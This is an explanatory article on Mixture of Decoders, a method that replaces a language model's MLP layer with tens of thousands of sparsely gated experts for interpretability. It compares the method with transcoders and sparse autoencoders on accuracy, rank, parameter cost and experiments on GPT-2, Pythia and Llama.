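# Mixture of Decoders (MxD): replacing a language model's MLP layers with sparsely active experts

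## Why do sparse replacements for MLP layers lose accuracy?

Mixture of Decoders (MxD) is a method for making part of a language model easier to interpret. It replaces one of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers with tens of thousands of sublayers, only a few of which act on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. They claim it stays much closer to the original layer than earlier sparse replacements do, and that its parts are about as interpretable.

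### The layer and its hidden units

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. The MLP layer takes in a vector x, a list of I numbers that represents the token at that point in the network. It puts out a vector y of O numbers, and the model adds y to its running representation of the token, the residual stream. Leaving out constant offsets, as all the formulas below do, the layer computes

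y = Dᵀφ(Eᵀx).

E is the encoder matrix, with I rows and H columns, so Eᵀx is a list of H numbers. The nonlinearity φ acts on each of these separately; a common choice, GELU, passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The results, z = φ(Eᵀx), are the hidden units. D is the decoder matrix, with H rows and O columns, and the output is a weighted sum of its rows:

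y = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_H d_H.

Each hidden unit therefore adds a fixed direction d_h to the output, scaled by a strength z_h that depends on the input. In the smallest GPT-2 model, x and y have 768 entries and there are 3,072 hidden units.

It is hard to tell what an MLP layer is doing from its hidden units' activations, because nearly all the units are nonzero on every token and they do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. One unit responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, and one concept is spread over many units. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Past that number,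 the directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up traces of others. Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, when features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with individual units.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this mixing under controlled conditions. They trained a small language model on children's stories, in which each MLP layer had 8,192 hidden units but could activate only eight per token. They then trained a dense layer with 1,024 hidden units to imitate one of those sparse layers. Each sparse unit corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, while each dense unit drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense unit combined words for body parts, expressions of time, and verbs following "they".

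### Three sparse substitutes

The usual remedy is to learn a much wider set of hidden units and allow only a few to be active at once. The three designs below do this. In their formulas, ŷ approximates y, E and D are newly learned matrices, and the function S sets most of its inputs to zero.

| Design | Input | Target | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | y | y | ŷ = DᵀS(Eᵀy) |
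| Transcoder | x | y | ŷ = DᵀS(Eᵀx) |
| Skip transcoder | x | y | ŷ = DᵀS(Eᵀx) + Wᵀx |

A sparse autoencoder takes the layer's output and rebuilds it from a few directions. It describes what the layer produced, and leaves the step from x to y inside the original layer. A transcoder takes the layer's input and has to arrive at the same output, so it is a model of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the design its first thorough test. Their version sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty on the size of the hidden units to the training loss:

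‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its hidden units, and a larger λ makes more of them zero.

This design makes it easier to trace how one layer influences another. The direct contribution of unit i in one transcoder to the input of unit j in a later one is z_i(d_i · e_j), where e_j is the input direction to which unit j responds. Only z_i varies with the text, because d_i · e_j is fixed by the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to work out that one transcoder unit in GPT-2 responds to semicolons in bracketed academic citations, and they did so before looking at any of the text that activates it.

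Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added the matrix W, which maps the input directly to the output. They reasoned that part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, and that a transcoder without W wastes hidden units imitating it.

### Sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability

Most recent work, including MxD, gets sparsity from the TopK rule, which computes all the hidden units, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 1.7) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7). In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) listed several advantages of TopK over a penalty on the size of the activations. The penalty shrinks every active unit, including those that ought to be large, and TopK does not. TopK also lets the experimenter set the number of active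 units directly, whereas a penalty requires trial and error with λ to reach the desired number. At equal sparsity, their TopK autoencoders reconstructed more accurately than those they trained with a penalty.

Researchers can't set interpretability directly, so they often use a small K as a proxy. They reason that a person explaining one output then has only K contributions to inspect, and that a rarely active unit has to specialise. Korznikov and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence for the second point. They had a language model describe hidden units from the texts that activated them most, then use the descriptions to tell activating from non-activating text. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With eight of 8,192 units active, accuracy averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of hidden units and 0.605 for a narrower dense model with equal language-modelling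 loss. Most of the improvement here therefore came from sparsity, and width alone added little, although the tests used five-layer models of children's stories, which have simpler things to represent than a general model does.

In larger models the relation is looser. On a similar test with Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues doubled K from 32 to 64. The score fell from 70.2% to 67.2% for sparse autoencoders and from 78.7% to 77.5% for transcoders, but rose from 80.9% to 81.1% for skip transcoders. The design affected the score far more than K did. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the number of active units worsened explanations based on token patterns but, up to a point, improved the match between single units and concepts chosen in advance. Training for sparsity may not even be necessary, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found the strongest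 activations of ordinary MLP neurons about as readable as those of transcoders. A small K is a reasonable proxy, but what the units mean still has to be tested separately.

### Measuring what a replacement loses

Making K smaller usually makes the replacement less accurate, and this is the sparsity–accuracy trade-off. Researchers measure accuracy in two ways.

Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the replacement's output and the original's, averaged over many tokens and divided by a baseline. Dividing by a baseline keeps layers with large outputs from looking worse than layers with small ones. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always guessing the average output, so a score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 is no better than that guess. Oldfield and colleagues divide by the length of the original output vector.

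The other measure is how much the replacement raises the whole model's loss. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the original model on 3.2 million tokens of web text and recorded its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. They then replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder and measured the loss on the same text. For a worst case, they also recorded the loss with the layer's output fixed at its average.

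Reconstruction error and the change in a model's predictions can disagree, because squared distance counts every error by its size, even if later layers don't use the part that is wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder, trained for reconstruction in the ordinary way, that had 593 units clustered around a single direction in which the activations vary a great deal. Scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained with an objective based on the model's predictions had two units there. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise found that the two measures can rank replacements in opposite orders.

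Paulo and colleagues found that, with K = 32 on Pythia-160M, cross-entropy rose by 1.10% with a sparse autoencoder in place, 1.23% with a transcoder and 0.73% with a skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, it rose by 1.60% with the autoencoder and 0.53% with the skip transcoder. Doubling K on Pythia-160M made the increase smaller for the autoencoder and the skip transcoder, as the trade-off predicts, but raised it to 1.46% for the plain transcoder. Single training runs evidently vary enough to hide the trend, so small differences between designs may not be reliable.

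Comparisons between transcoders and sparse autoencoders have produced conflicting results. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal or better on three models. The Gemma Scope team, which released an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of one of those models. Shi and colleagues note that each group may have tuned its training recipe to favour one design.

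Language models improve so slowly with scale that even a one per cent increase in loss corresponds to a large difference in training. When Gao and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million hidden units into GPT-4's residual stream, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the same activations to zero. The score is high mostly because zeroing the activations does so much damage.

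### One set of active units, one subspace

Part of the loss may come from the form of the transcoder. Suppose K units are active on some input. The output is then the sum of z_h d_h over those units. The strengths z_h change with the input, but the directions d_h do not, so as long as the same units stay active, every output lies in the subspace spanned by their directions, which has at most K dimensions.

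For example, suppose the original layer copies its three-dimensional input, y = x. The transcoder has three hidden units, each of which copies one entry of x to the same entry of the output, and TopK keeps the two units with the largest activations (K = 2). For the input (3, 2, 0.5), TopK removes the third unit, and the output is (3, 2, 0). If the third entry of the input rises to 0.9 and then to 1.5, the original layer's output changes with it, but the transcoder's stays at (3, 2, 0), because with the first two units active its output must lie in the plane where the third entry is zero. Once the third entry passes 2, say at 2.1, the third unit replaces the second, and the output jumps to (3, 0, 2.1), in the plane where the second entry is zero.

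The restriction applies to the input side as well. While the set A stays fixed, each active unit is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so the whole transcoder acts as a single matrix of rank at most K (the rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can write to). Paulo and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary MLP layer. If the layer's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, the layer also acts as a single matrix within each region of inputs, but that matrix has relatively high rank. For GPT-2, a transcoder with K = 32 can write to at most 32 independent directions at a time in a 768-dimensional output space.

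More hidden units help because they supply more sets and therefore more subspaces to choose from. Oldfield and colleagues gave their GPT-2 transcoders 24,576 units, eight times as many as the original layer. In principle, enough width removes the error altogether. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with K = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate unit for every possible activation, though it would explain nothing. The subspace argument therefore shows how a small K reduces accuracy at practical widths, but it does not prove that a sparse replacement must be inaccurate. Oldfield and colleagues say only that the restriction "potentially" limits accuracy.

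The results for skip transcoders fit this account. The added matrix W can have full rank and acts on every token, so the output is no longer confined to the span of the K active directions. In the toy case, setting W to the identity matrix and the decoder directions of the three hidden units to zero reproduces the input exactly. On Pythia-160M, the skip connection cut the loss increase from 1.23% to 0.73%. The extra parameters are unlikely to explain this, since the skip connection raised the count only from 37.7 to 38.4 million in the GPT-2 versions that Oldfield and colleagues trained. But W is the same for every token, whereas the original layer behaves like a different matrix in different regions of its input. Any variation in the mapping from token to token must still come from the K active hidden units. MxD instead keeps the hidden units dense and limits the number of active sublayers,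 which Oldfield and colleagues describe as moving from neuron-level to layer-level sparsity.

### Why accuracy matters

A transcoder can still be useful as a simplified picture of the layer, despite the lost accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues used one to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, a task that relies heavily on one MLP layer. When they kept only a handful of units and set the rest to zero, the transcoder did better than the original layer did with the same number of its hidden units. But even the full transcoder did not match the full original layer on this task.

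Oldfield and colleagues give two reasons for wanting more accurate replacements. The first is that an inaccurate replacement may miss part of what the model does, possibly including features for which the replacement has no unit. Shi and colleagues cite a study that traced behaviour in the small model Pythia-70M through sparse-autoencoder units and kept the reconstruction errors as extra terms. Removing those terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the explanation depended on a part nobody had interpreted. Transcoders have a similar weakness, because the fixed connections between their units describe the model only as far as the transcoder and the model agree. Both accuracy measures test output faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement's outputs match the original's. Oldfield and colleagues call it "some evidence" that the replacement's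 parts together emulate the original. It cannot be much more than that, since two different computations can give the same outputs on the tested text.

Their second, practical reason is that a replacement that preserves the model's performance can take the layer's place, so that the model computes with the readable units. A sparse autoencoder on the layer's output cannot replace the layer, however accurate it is, because it needs that output as its input. A transcoder can in principle, but if it makes the model noticeably worse, a developer has to keep the original layer running and compute the transcoder's units alongside it. This adds computation for every token, and the readable units then only describe what the original layer does.

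## How does a Mixture of Decoders layer work?

An MxD layer receives the same input x as the MLP layer it replaces and has to produce the same output y. It computes two lists of numbers from x: a dense list of hidden units, much like the original layer's, and a sparse list of coefficients, which determines which experts act on the token and how strongly. The numbers below are for the smallest GPT-2 model, where Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490 experts.

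### One token through the layer

The encoder computes z = φ(Eᵀx), with as many hidden units as the original layer (H = 3,072) and the same nonlinearity φ. The layer does not force any of these units to zero. It learns E from scratch, so its hidden units need not match the original ones.

The gate has its own matrix G, with one column per expert. Multiplying Gᵀx gives 21,490 scores. The gate sets negative scores to zero and then applies the TopK rule:

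a = TopK(Gᵀx).

The surviving scores are the coefficients. They don't have to add up to one, so a token can activate its experts strongly or weakly overall.

Each expert is a matrix Wₙ with H rows and O columns, the same shape as the decoder of an MLP layer, hence the name Mixture of Decoders. The output is

ŷ = a₁W₁ᵀz + a₂W₂ᵀz + … + a_N W_Nᵀz.

With K = 32, at most 32 of the 21,490 terms are nonzero, and each depends on all 3,072 hidden units. An active expert adds a linear function of z to the output, whereas an active unit in a transcoder adds one fixed direction. This makes MxD a mixture of experts, a type of layer in which a gate sends each input to a few of many sublayers. Developers of large language models mostly use such layers to add parameters without a matching increase in computation.

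### Fitting the experts into the budget

If every expert had its own matrix, the experts would need N·H·O parameters. For GPT-2 that is 21,490 × 3,072 × 768, or about 50.7 billion, roughly 400 times the parameter count of the whole model. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters, Oldfield and colleagues estimate that a single layer would need 2.16 trillion.

They avoid this by building all the experts from one shared decoder matrix D, with H rows and O columns. Expert n has only a vector cₙ of O numbers to itself, and its matrix is

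Wₙ = D·diag(cₙ),

where diag(cₙ) is the square matrix with the entries of cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it scales the first column of D by the first entry of cₙ, the second column by the second entry, and so on. Row h of the expert's matrix is therefore cₙ * d_h, where d_h is row h of D and * is the Hadamard product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

If C is the matrix whose rows are the vectors cₙ, the experts now need O(N + H) parameters, about 18.9 million. The encoder and gate bring the layer to the same size as the transcoder it competes with. Leaving out constant offsets, the counts are:

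| Part | MxD | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder E | 2,359,296 | 18,874,368 |
| Gate G | 16,504,320 | none |
| Decoder D | 2,359,296 | 18,874,368 |
| Expert vectors C | 16,504,320 | none |
| Total | 37,727,232 | 37,748,736 |

Each additional expert adds 1,536 parameters, 768 in G and 768 in C. Each additional transcoder unit adds the same number, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. With the same number of parameters, an MxD can therefore have almost as many experts as the transcoder has hidden units. It has about 3,072 fewer than the transcoder's 24,576 because its dense hidden units also use parameters.

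### The short form

The layer never has to build the matrices Wₙ. Writing out the output as a sum over experts and hidden units gives

ŷ = Σₙ Σ_h aₙ z_h (cₙ * d_h).

The Hadamard product distributes over addition just as ordinary multiplication does, so this double sum is what results from multiplying out two brackets:

ŷ = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) * (Σ_h z_h d_h) = (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz).

The two forms agree in an example with two hidden units, two outputs and two active experts. Let the rows of D be (1, 0) and (2, 1), and let z = (3, 1), c₁ = (1, 1), c₂ = (0.5, −2) and a = (1, 2).

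The long way to get the output is to compute each expert's output separately and then take their weighted sum. W₁ equals D, so W₁ᵀz = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(2, 1) = (5, 1). W₂ has the rows (0.5, 0) and (1, −2), so W₂ᵀz = 3·(0.5, 0) + 1·(1, −2) = (2.5, −2). The weighted sum is 1·(5, 1) + 2·(2.5, −2) = (10, −3).

The shorter calculation gives Cᵀa = 1·(1, 1) + 2·(0.5, −2) = (2, −3) and Dᵀz = (5, 1). Their Hadamard product is again (10, −3).

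With the short form, running the experts takes very little computation. The layer multiplies z by D once, adds up K rows of C, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Most of the remaining computation is in the gate, which scores every expert before discarding any. For GPT-2 with K = 32, the whole layer needs about 21.2 million multiplications per token, compared with 18.9 million for the transcoder and 4.7 million for the original MLP layer. Replacing the original layer with an MxD therefore still requires about four and a half times as many multiplications. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge the amount of computation the gate needs and suggest reducing it by arranging the experts in a hierarchy or using faster retrieval methods.

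### Why the experts keep full rank

The paper's main theoretical result is that every expert has the same rank as D, provided that cₙ has no zero entry. Multiplying a matrix by another can't raise its rank, so the rank of Wₙ = D·diag(cₙ) is at most the rank of D. If no entry of cₙ is zero, diag(cₙ) has an inverse, whose diagonal entries are the reciprocals of the entries of cₙ. Then D = Wₙ·diag(cₙ)⁻¹, so the rank of D is also at most the rank of Wₙ, and the two ranks are equal.

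In the example, D and both experts have rank 2. If c₂ were (0.5, 0), the second column of W₂ would be all zeros and W₂ would have rank 1. In general, each zero entry can lower an expert's rank by at most one, so a few zeros would reduce it only slightly in a layer with 768 outputs.

Oldfield and colleagues also measured the rank of trained experts. They divided each expert's rank by the largest value its shape allows and averaged the results over the first 2,000 experts of a layer trained with K = 32. The average was 0.99 for all four base models, or about 760 out of 768 for GPT-2. This rules out a collapse to a few directions, but it is weaker evidence about how much the experts use each direction, because a direction adds one to the rank even if the matrix's output along it is tiny.

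Because its experts have high rank, an MxD's output is not confined to a K-dimensional subspace as a transcoder's is. Even while the same experts stay active, changes in z can move the output in every direction, provided D has full rank and no entry of Cᵀa is zero. For example, an MxD can exactly reproduce the earlier layer that copies its three-dimensional input, which a transcoder with K = 2 could not. Six GELU hidden units are enough, two for each entry, because GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t. The MxD needs only one active expert, with c = (1, 1, 1) and a coefficient that stays at 1.

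### What the experts share

By the lemma, the experts inherit their rank from D, but they also share D itself. Every expert receives the same vector Dᵀz and can only rescale its entries. For GPT-2, an expert has 768 free parameters, whereas an independent matrix of the same shape would have 2.36 million.

This restricts what an expert can compute. It can enlarge an entry of the output, shrink it or reverse its sign, but it can't change the mix of hidden units that produced the entry. In the example above, the first row of D has a zero in its second entry, so the second entry of Dᵀz comes entirely from the second hidden unit. No choice of c₂ can make that entry of the expert's output depend on the first hidden unit. An expert also can't move a value from one entry to another, or use some of the hidden units and ignore the rest. Describing an MxD as "tens of thousands of specialized sublayers"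 is accurate only if a sublayer can be this dependent on the others.

Together, the active experts rescale Dᵀz once, elementwise, by the vector Cᵀa. For a fixed set of K active experts, Cᵀa lies in a subspace of at most K dimensions, as a transcoder's output does. MxD applies the sparsity constraint to these scaling factors instead of the output, and Dᵀz stays dense.

In principle, the dense half of an MxD could reproduce the original layer by itself. If E and D were exact copies of the original layer's matrices, and one expert had a vector of ones and a constant coefficient of 1, the MxD would have no error at K = 1. It would also explain nothing, because it would be the same layer. A transcoder would need to be enormously wide to copy the layer in such an uninformative way, but an MxD has the required hidden units from the start. Trained MxDs do not go this far, although they tend to develop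 a shared expert that is active on nearly every token.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues note in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that MxD's transforms have full rank but share parameters, while their own method gives each transform a separate low-rank matrix.

### Layers with gated linear units

Most recent language models use a gated linear unit (GLU) in their MLP layers. Its hidden units are products of two projections of the input:

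z = ψ(E_GLUᵀx) * (Eᵀx),

where E_GLU is a second encoder matrix and ψ is a nonlinearity such as Swish, a smooth function similar to GELU. The MxD formula uses z but places no conditions on how the encoder computes it. To replace a GLU layer, Oldfield and colleagues therefore use GLU hidden units and leave the rest of the design alone.

The match between the encoders is important. On Llama-3.2-3B, whose original layers use Swish GLUs, MxDs with GELU or ReLU encoders (ReLU sets negative values to zero) had almost ten times the reconstruction error of an MxD with the same kind of encoder as the original. On the other three models, which use GELU, using ReLU in the MxD instead increased the error, at most doubling it. MxD's accuracy evidently depends on closely imitating the dense part of the original layer, as well as on the experts.

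A GLU encoder already has the form of an MxD. If its first factor, ψ(E_GLUᵀx), plays the role of the coefficients a, then

z = (Iᵀa) * (Eᵀx),

where I is the identity matrix. This is the short form with I in place of C and E in place of D. The vector cₙ of each "expert" is a row of the identity matrix, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The expert's matrix E·diag(cₙ) keeps one column of E and deletes the others, so its rank is at most 1. The condition in the lemma fails as badly as it can.

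Each rank-1 expert in an ordinary GLU affects only one entry of z, which does no harm because nearly all the experts are active at once. If only 32 could be active, only 32 entries of z would be nonzero. The GLU encoder becomes an MxD-style mixture if a learned matrix replaces I, so that each expert affects every entry, and a gate makes the coefficients sparse and non-negative.

### Two earlier designs

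Zadouri, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing Mixture of Experts to the Limit*, had used a very similar product to fine-tune a language model to follow instructions while leaving its original weights fixed. They built on (IA)³, which learns vectors that rescale some of the model's activations, including the hidden units of its MLP layers. Their version, Mixture of Vectors (MoV), learns several such vectors for each place. A small router gives each vector a weight for the current token, and the model rescales its activations by the weighted average. With 30 vectors per place, the number of parameters MoV trained was 0.68% of the total in a three-billion-parameter model. It averaged 60.6% on eight unseen tasks, compared with 52.9% for plain (IA)³ and 60.1% for fine-tuning the whole model.

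In an MLP layer, a MoV expert amounts to diag(cₙ)·D, while an MxD expert is D·diag(cₙ). MoV rescales the hidden units before they reach the decoder, and MxD rescales the decoder's output. A MoV vector has H numbers and an MxD vector has O, and in GPT-2 H is four times O. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that MxD gets around four times as many experts from the same number of parameters. That ratio leaves out the gate, where each expert needs another 768 numbers. With the gate included, an expert takes 3,840 numbers in MoV and 1,536 in MxD, a ratio of 2.5.

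The extra parameters in a MoV expert don't give it a higher rank, but they let it switch off individual hidden units, which an MxD expert can't do. For interpretability, Oldfield and colleagues prefer more experts to more flexible ones. MoV used between 10 and 60 experts, far too few to give each narrow concept its own.

The other predecessor is Oldfield's own, with partly different co-authors. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) introduced the μMoE layer, which also builds its experts from shared parts. In its simpler version, the weight from hidden unit h to output o in expert n is a sum of R products:

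Wₙ(h, o) = p₁(n)q₁(h)s₁(o) + … + p_R(n)q_R(h)s_R(o).

All experts share the vectors q and s, and each has R numbers of its own. The total is R(N + H + O) parameters, and no expert can have a rank above R. MxD is the special case where R = O and each s vector contains a single 1, in a different position for each vector. It therefore cannot learn the output directions, but it needs no parameters for them and can reach full rank. A second μMoE version, based on a different factorization, needs even fewer parameters for each additional expert (16 plus the gate), but it also restricts the experts' rank unless its other dimensions are large.

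Oldfield and colleagues found that lowering the rank of an MxD reduced its accuracy, although earlier results had made low rank seem acceptable. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* reports that GPT-2 and an image model trained with μMoE layers throughout performed about as well as the ordinary versions. In an already trained image model, replacing each MLP weight matrix with an approximation of half the rank barely changed the accuracy. But a model trained with low-rank layers from the start can adapt its other layers to them, whereas an MxD has to imitate a layer whose weights are already fixed.

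### Training

Training an MxD requires only the inputs and outputs of the original layer. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the loss is the reconstruction error, which for a single token is

‖MLP(x) − MxD(x)‖² / ‖MLP(x)‖.

The loss divides the reconstruction error by the length of the original output rather than by its square, so the same percentage error still adds more to the loss on tokens with large outputs. With TopK, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. It also leaves out the language model's prediction error, so any improvement in prediction is a by-product of accurate reconstruction.

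Oldfield and colleagues trained each layer on 480 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens. They set D to zero at the start and added a constant offset equal to the original layer's average output, so the untrained MxD outputs that average for every token. At the first step only D and the offset can change, because the other matrices affect the output only through D.

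After that, every token updates D, but each token updates the vectors and gate columns of only the K experts active on it. With K = 32 and perfectly even use, each of GPT-2's 21,490 experts would be active on about 715,000 of the 480 million tokens. Oldfield and colleagues expect these selective updates to make experts specialise, because the gate sends similar tokens to the same experts. Selective updates also create a risk of dead experts, which never improve because the gate never selects them. The μMoE layer avoided TopK partly for this reason. MxD uses TopK, and Oldfield and colleagues found that a low learning rate (0.0001) was enough to prevent dead experts.

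Each run replaces one layer of one model. The sizes and approximate training times with K = 32 were:

| Base model | Hidden units | Experts | Parameters in the MxD | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3,072 | 21,490 | 37.7 million | 8 h 35 min (RTX 3090) |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 28,658 | 67.1 million | 8 h 35 min (RTX 3090) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 57,330 | 268.4 million | 23 h 25 min (A100) |
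| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 86,015 | 604 million | 48 h 4 min (A100) |

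## How accurate and how interpretable are the experts?

Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with transcoders of the same size, and with slightly larger skip transcoders, on four language models: GPT-2 (124M), Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### Accuracy at each level of sparsity

The main test compared three designs on four models at five values of K, with one training run for each combination, or 60 trained layers in total. MxDs had the lowest cross-entropy loss at every K, and beat even the skip transcoder for Llama, which had 10 million more parameters. Their loss also changed little as K fell. At the smallest K, their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoders'.

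A second test trained another 48 layers, replacing a different MLP layer in each model at four values of K. MxDs again did clearly better at small K in all four models. Together, the two tests give the 108 layers that Chrysos (2026) cites in *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, a summary of a talk on the method. Only 36 of them are MxDs, and the rest are baselines. Each combination was trained once, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. However, the overall ranking holds across four models and two layers in each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

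Oldfield and colleagues say that their experiments give direct evidence only for models of up to three billion parameters. In an appendix, they add a first result on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, with K = 32. To fit the model into memory, they used half-precision numbers, an eighth of the usual batch size and narrower replacement layers, and they stopped before training was complete. The reconstruction errors were:

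| Training steps | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | MxD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.098 |
| 30,000 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| 50,000 | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.069 |

At the last step, the MxD's error was 42% below the transcoder's and 26% below the skip transcoder's. The ranking is the same as in the smaller models, but the lead is much less than tenfold. The test doesn't include cross-entropy loss.

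Oldfield and colleagues also compared the text that GPT-2 and Pythia-410M generated with and without each replacement layer. They had the models continue the first four words of 512 web texts for 32 tokens, then counted how many continuations still matched the original model's after one word, two words and so on. This is a strict test because one different word changes the context for every word after it. MxDs matched the original far more often than the other designs did.

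The paper prints the opening words of the first eight continuations for each model. With Pythia-410M, the MxD reproduced seven of the eight exactly, the transcoder three and the skip transcoder one. With GPT-2, the MxD reproduced four, the transcoder none and the skip transcoder one. The MxD continuations that differed from the original were usually still fluent. For example, after "There are times when", the original GPT-2's text was about being more careful with food, while the MxD version's was about looking out for a new job.

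MxDs are slightly slower than transcoders of the same size. In a benchmark comparing an MxD with 8,192 experts to a transcoder with 9,216 units, the MxD took 1.457 milliseconds to process a batch of 512 inputs and the transcoder took 1.394. Their memory use differed by less than 1%.

### Where the accuracy comes from

High-rank experts account for some of the improvement. To test this, Oldfield and colleagues trained three μMoE layers, whose experts also share parameters but can have low rank. They kept the same kind of encoder and gate, set K to 32, and varied the rank while adjusting the number of experts to keep the parameter count fixed. Layers close to full rank preserved the model's loss well, but lower-rank layers did notably worse. The lower-rank layers had more experts, which should have helped them, so the result is good evidence that rank matters.

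Even the lower-rank μMoE layers did far better than transcoders, so most of MxD's lead over transcoders must come from something other than full rank. One candidate is the dense list of hidden units, which μMoE and MxD layers both have. Rank could still contribute, because a low-rank expert may write to many more directions than a transcoder. In GPT-2, half of full rank is 384 directions, compared with 32 for a transcoder with K = 32.

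On Llama, giving the MxD an encoder without a GLU raised its error almost tenfold. That increase is about as large as the biggest gap between MxDs and transcoders in the main test, so much of the MxD's advantage may come from its dense encoder. The Llama transcoder had 98,304 hidden units and 604 million parameters, which leaves no room for the second encoder matrix that a GLU needs. The comparison on Llama therefore changes two things at once, because the MxD replaces sparse units with experts and also uses the original layer's type of encoder. A transcoder with a GLU encoder would help separate the two effects, but Oldfield and colleagues did not include one.

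All three designs used TopK, so the choice of sparsity rule does not explain the difference. Oldfield and colleagues also trained MxDs and transcoders on GPT-2 with a penalty on activation size instead of TopK, and both preserved the model's loss less well.

The results may be flat across K because a few well-chosen experts are enough for each token, or because the dense hidden units account for most of the accuracy whichever experts are active. The accuracy tests can't show which explanation is right.

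### What single experts respond to

All the interpretability tests use layers with K = 32. Oldfield and colleagues began by printing text that activated the first nine experts in the GPT-2 and Pythia-410M layers. They took the experts in numerical order rather than picking the best examples, and included both weak and strong activations. In GPT-2, some experts responded to punctuation, names or months. In Pythia-410M, some responded to online multiplayer games, abbreviations or particular words in certain contexts. They describe the specialisation as moderate.

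Oldfield and colleagues also counted how often each expert was active over about a million tokens. The distribution was similar to that for transcoder units, with very few dead experts and a small cluster of experts active on roughly one token in a hundred. The training loss has no term to prevent uneven use, and they say other settings might need one.

The main quantitative test asks whether a single expert can predict a known concept. There were 24 tasks at the level of whole texts: four news topics, five programming languages, five European languages, eight professions in short biographies, and positive or negative sentiment in product reviews. For each task, Oldfield and colleagues did the following:

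1. They ran up to 128 tokens of each text through the model and averaged each unit's activation over the tokens.
2. They kept the 100 units whose averages differed most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
3. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on each of these units alone.
4. They reported the best F1 score on texts held out from training. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the positive texts and raises few false alarms.

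MxD experts were competitive with transcoder units on these tasks and did better than sparse autoencoder units on news topics. Ten further tasks used a person's surname tokens to predict one of six occupations, whether the person was alive, or the person's recorded gender. On average, MxDs did slightly worse than the baselines on these ten. Oldfield and colleagues regard this test as weak evidence because it assumes that the layers should have learned such facts about individuals. They also looked for units that recognise compound words but found no predictive ones in any of the trained models.

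The classifiers used each expert's score before TopK and before the gate sets negative scores to zero. This score is the product of the token's input vector and one column of G, so it doesn't depend on the expert's own matrix or on whether the expert was active. A high F1 means the gate has learned a direction corresponding to the concept, but it doesn't show that the expert contributes anything related to that concept to the output.

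### Steering with an expert

The steering test deals with the output side. To steer with a transcoder unit, Oldfield and colleagues added a multiple of its decoder direction to the layer's output:

ŷ = y + λdₙ.

The addition is the same vector on every token. To steer with an MxD expert, they added a multiple of the expert's output:

ŷ = y + λWₙᵀz = y + λ(cₙ * Dᵀz).

Steering amounts to raising the expert's coefficient by λ, and its effect depends on the token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rows of D were (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the second expert had c₂ = (0.5, −2). With λ = 1, steering adds (2.5, −2) on a token with hidden units (3, 1), but (0.5, 0) on a token with hidden units (1, 0). If an entry of Dᵀz changes sign, so does the amount that steering adds to that entry of the output. An expert therefore has no single output direction that a person could inspect once and apply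 to every token.

Oldfield and colleagues steered the model with each of the first 100 units of each layer, using λ = 100. For every unit, the model wrote ten 32-token continuations of "Let's talk about". Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, scored each set of ten from 0 to 1 for how clearly the texts shared a theme or style, and separately for grammatical fluency. MxDs' average scores were competitive with the baselines', with a similar trade-off between a consistent theme and fluent text.

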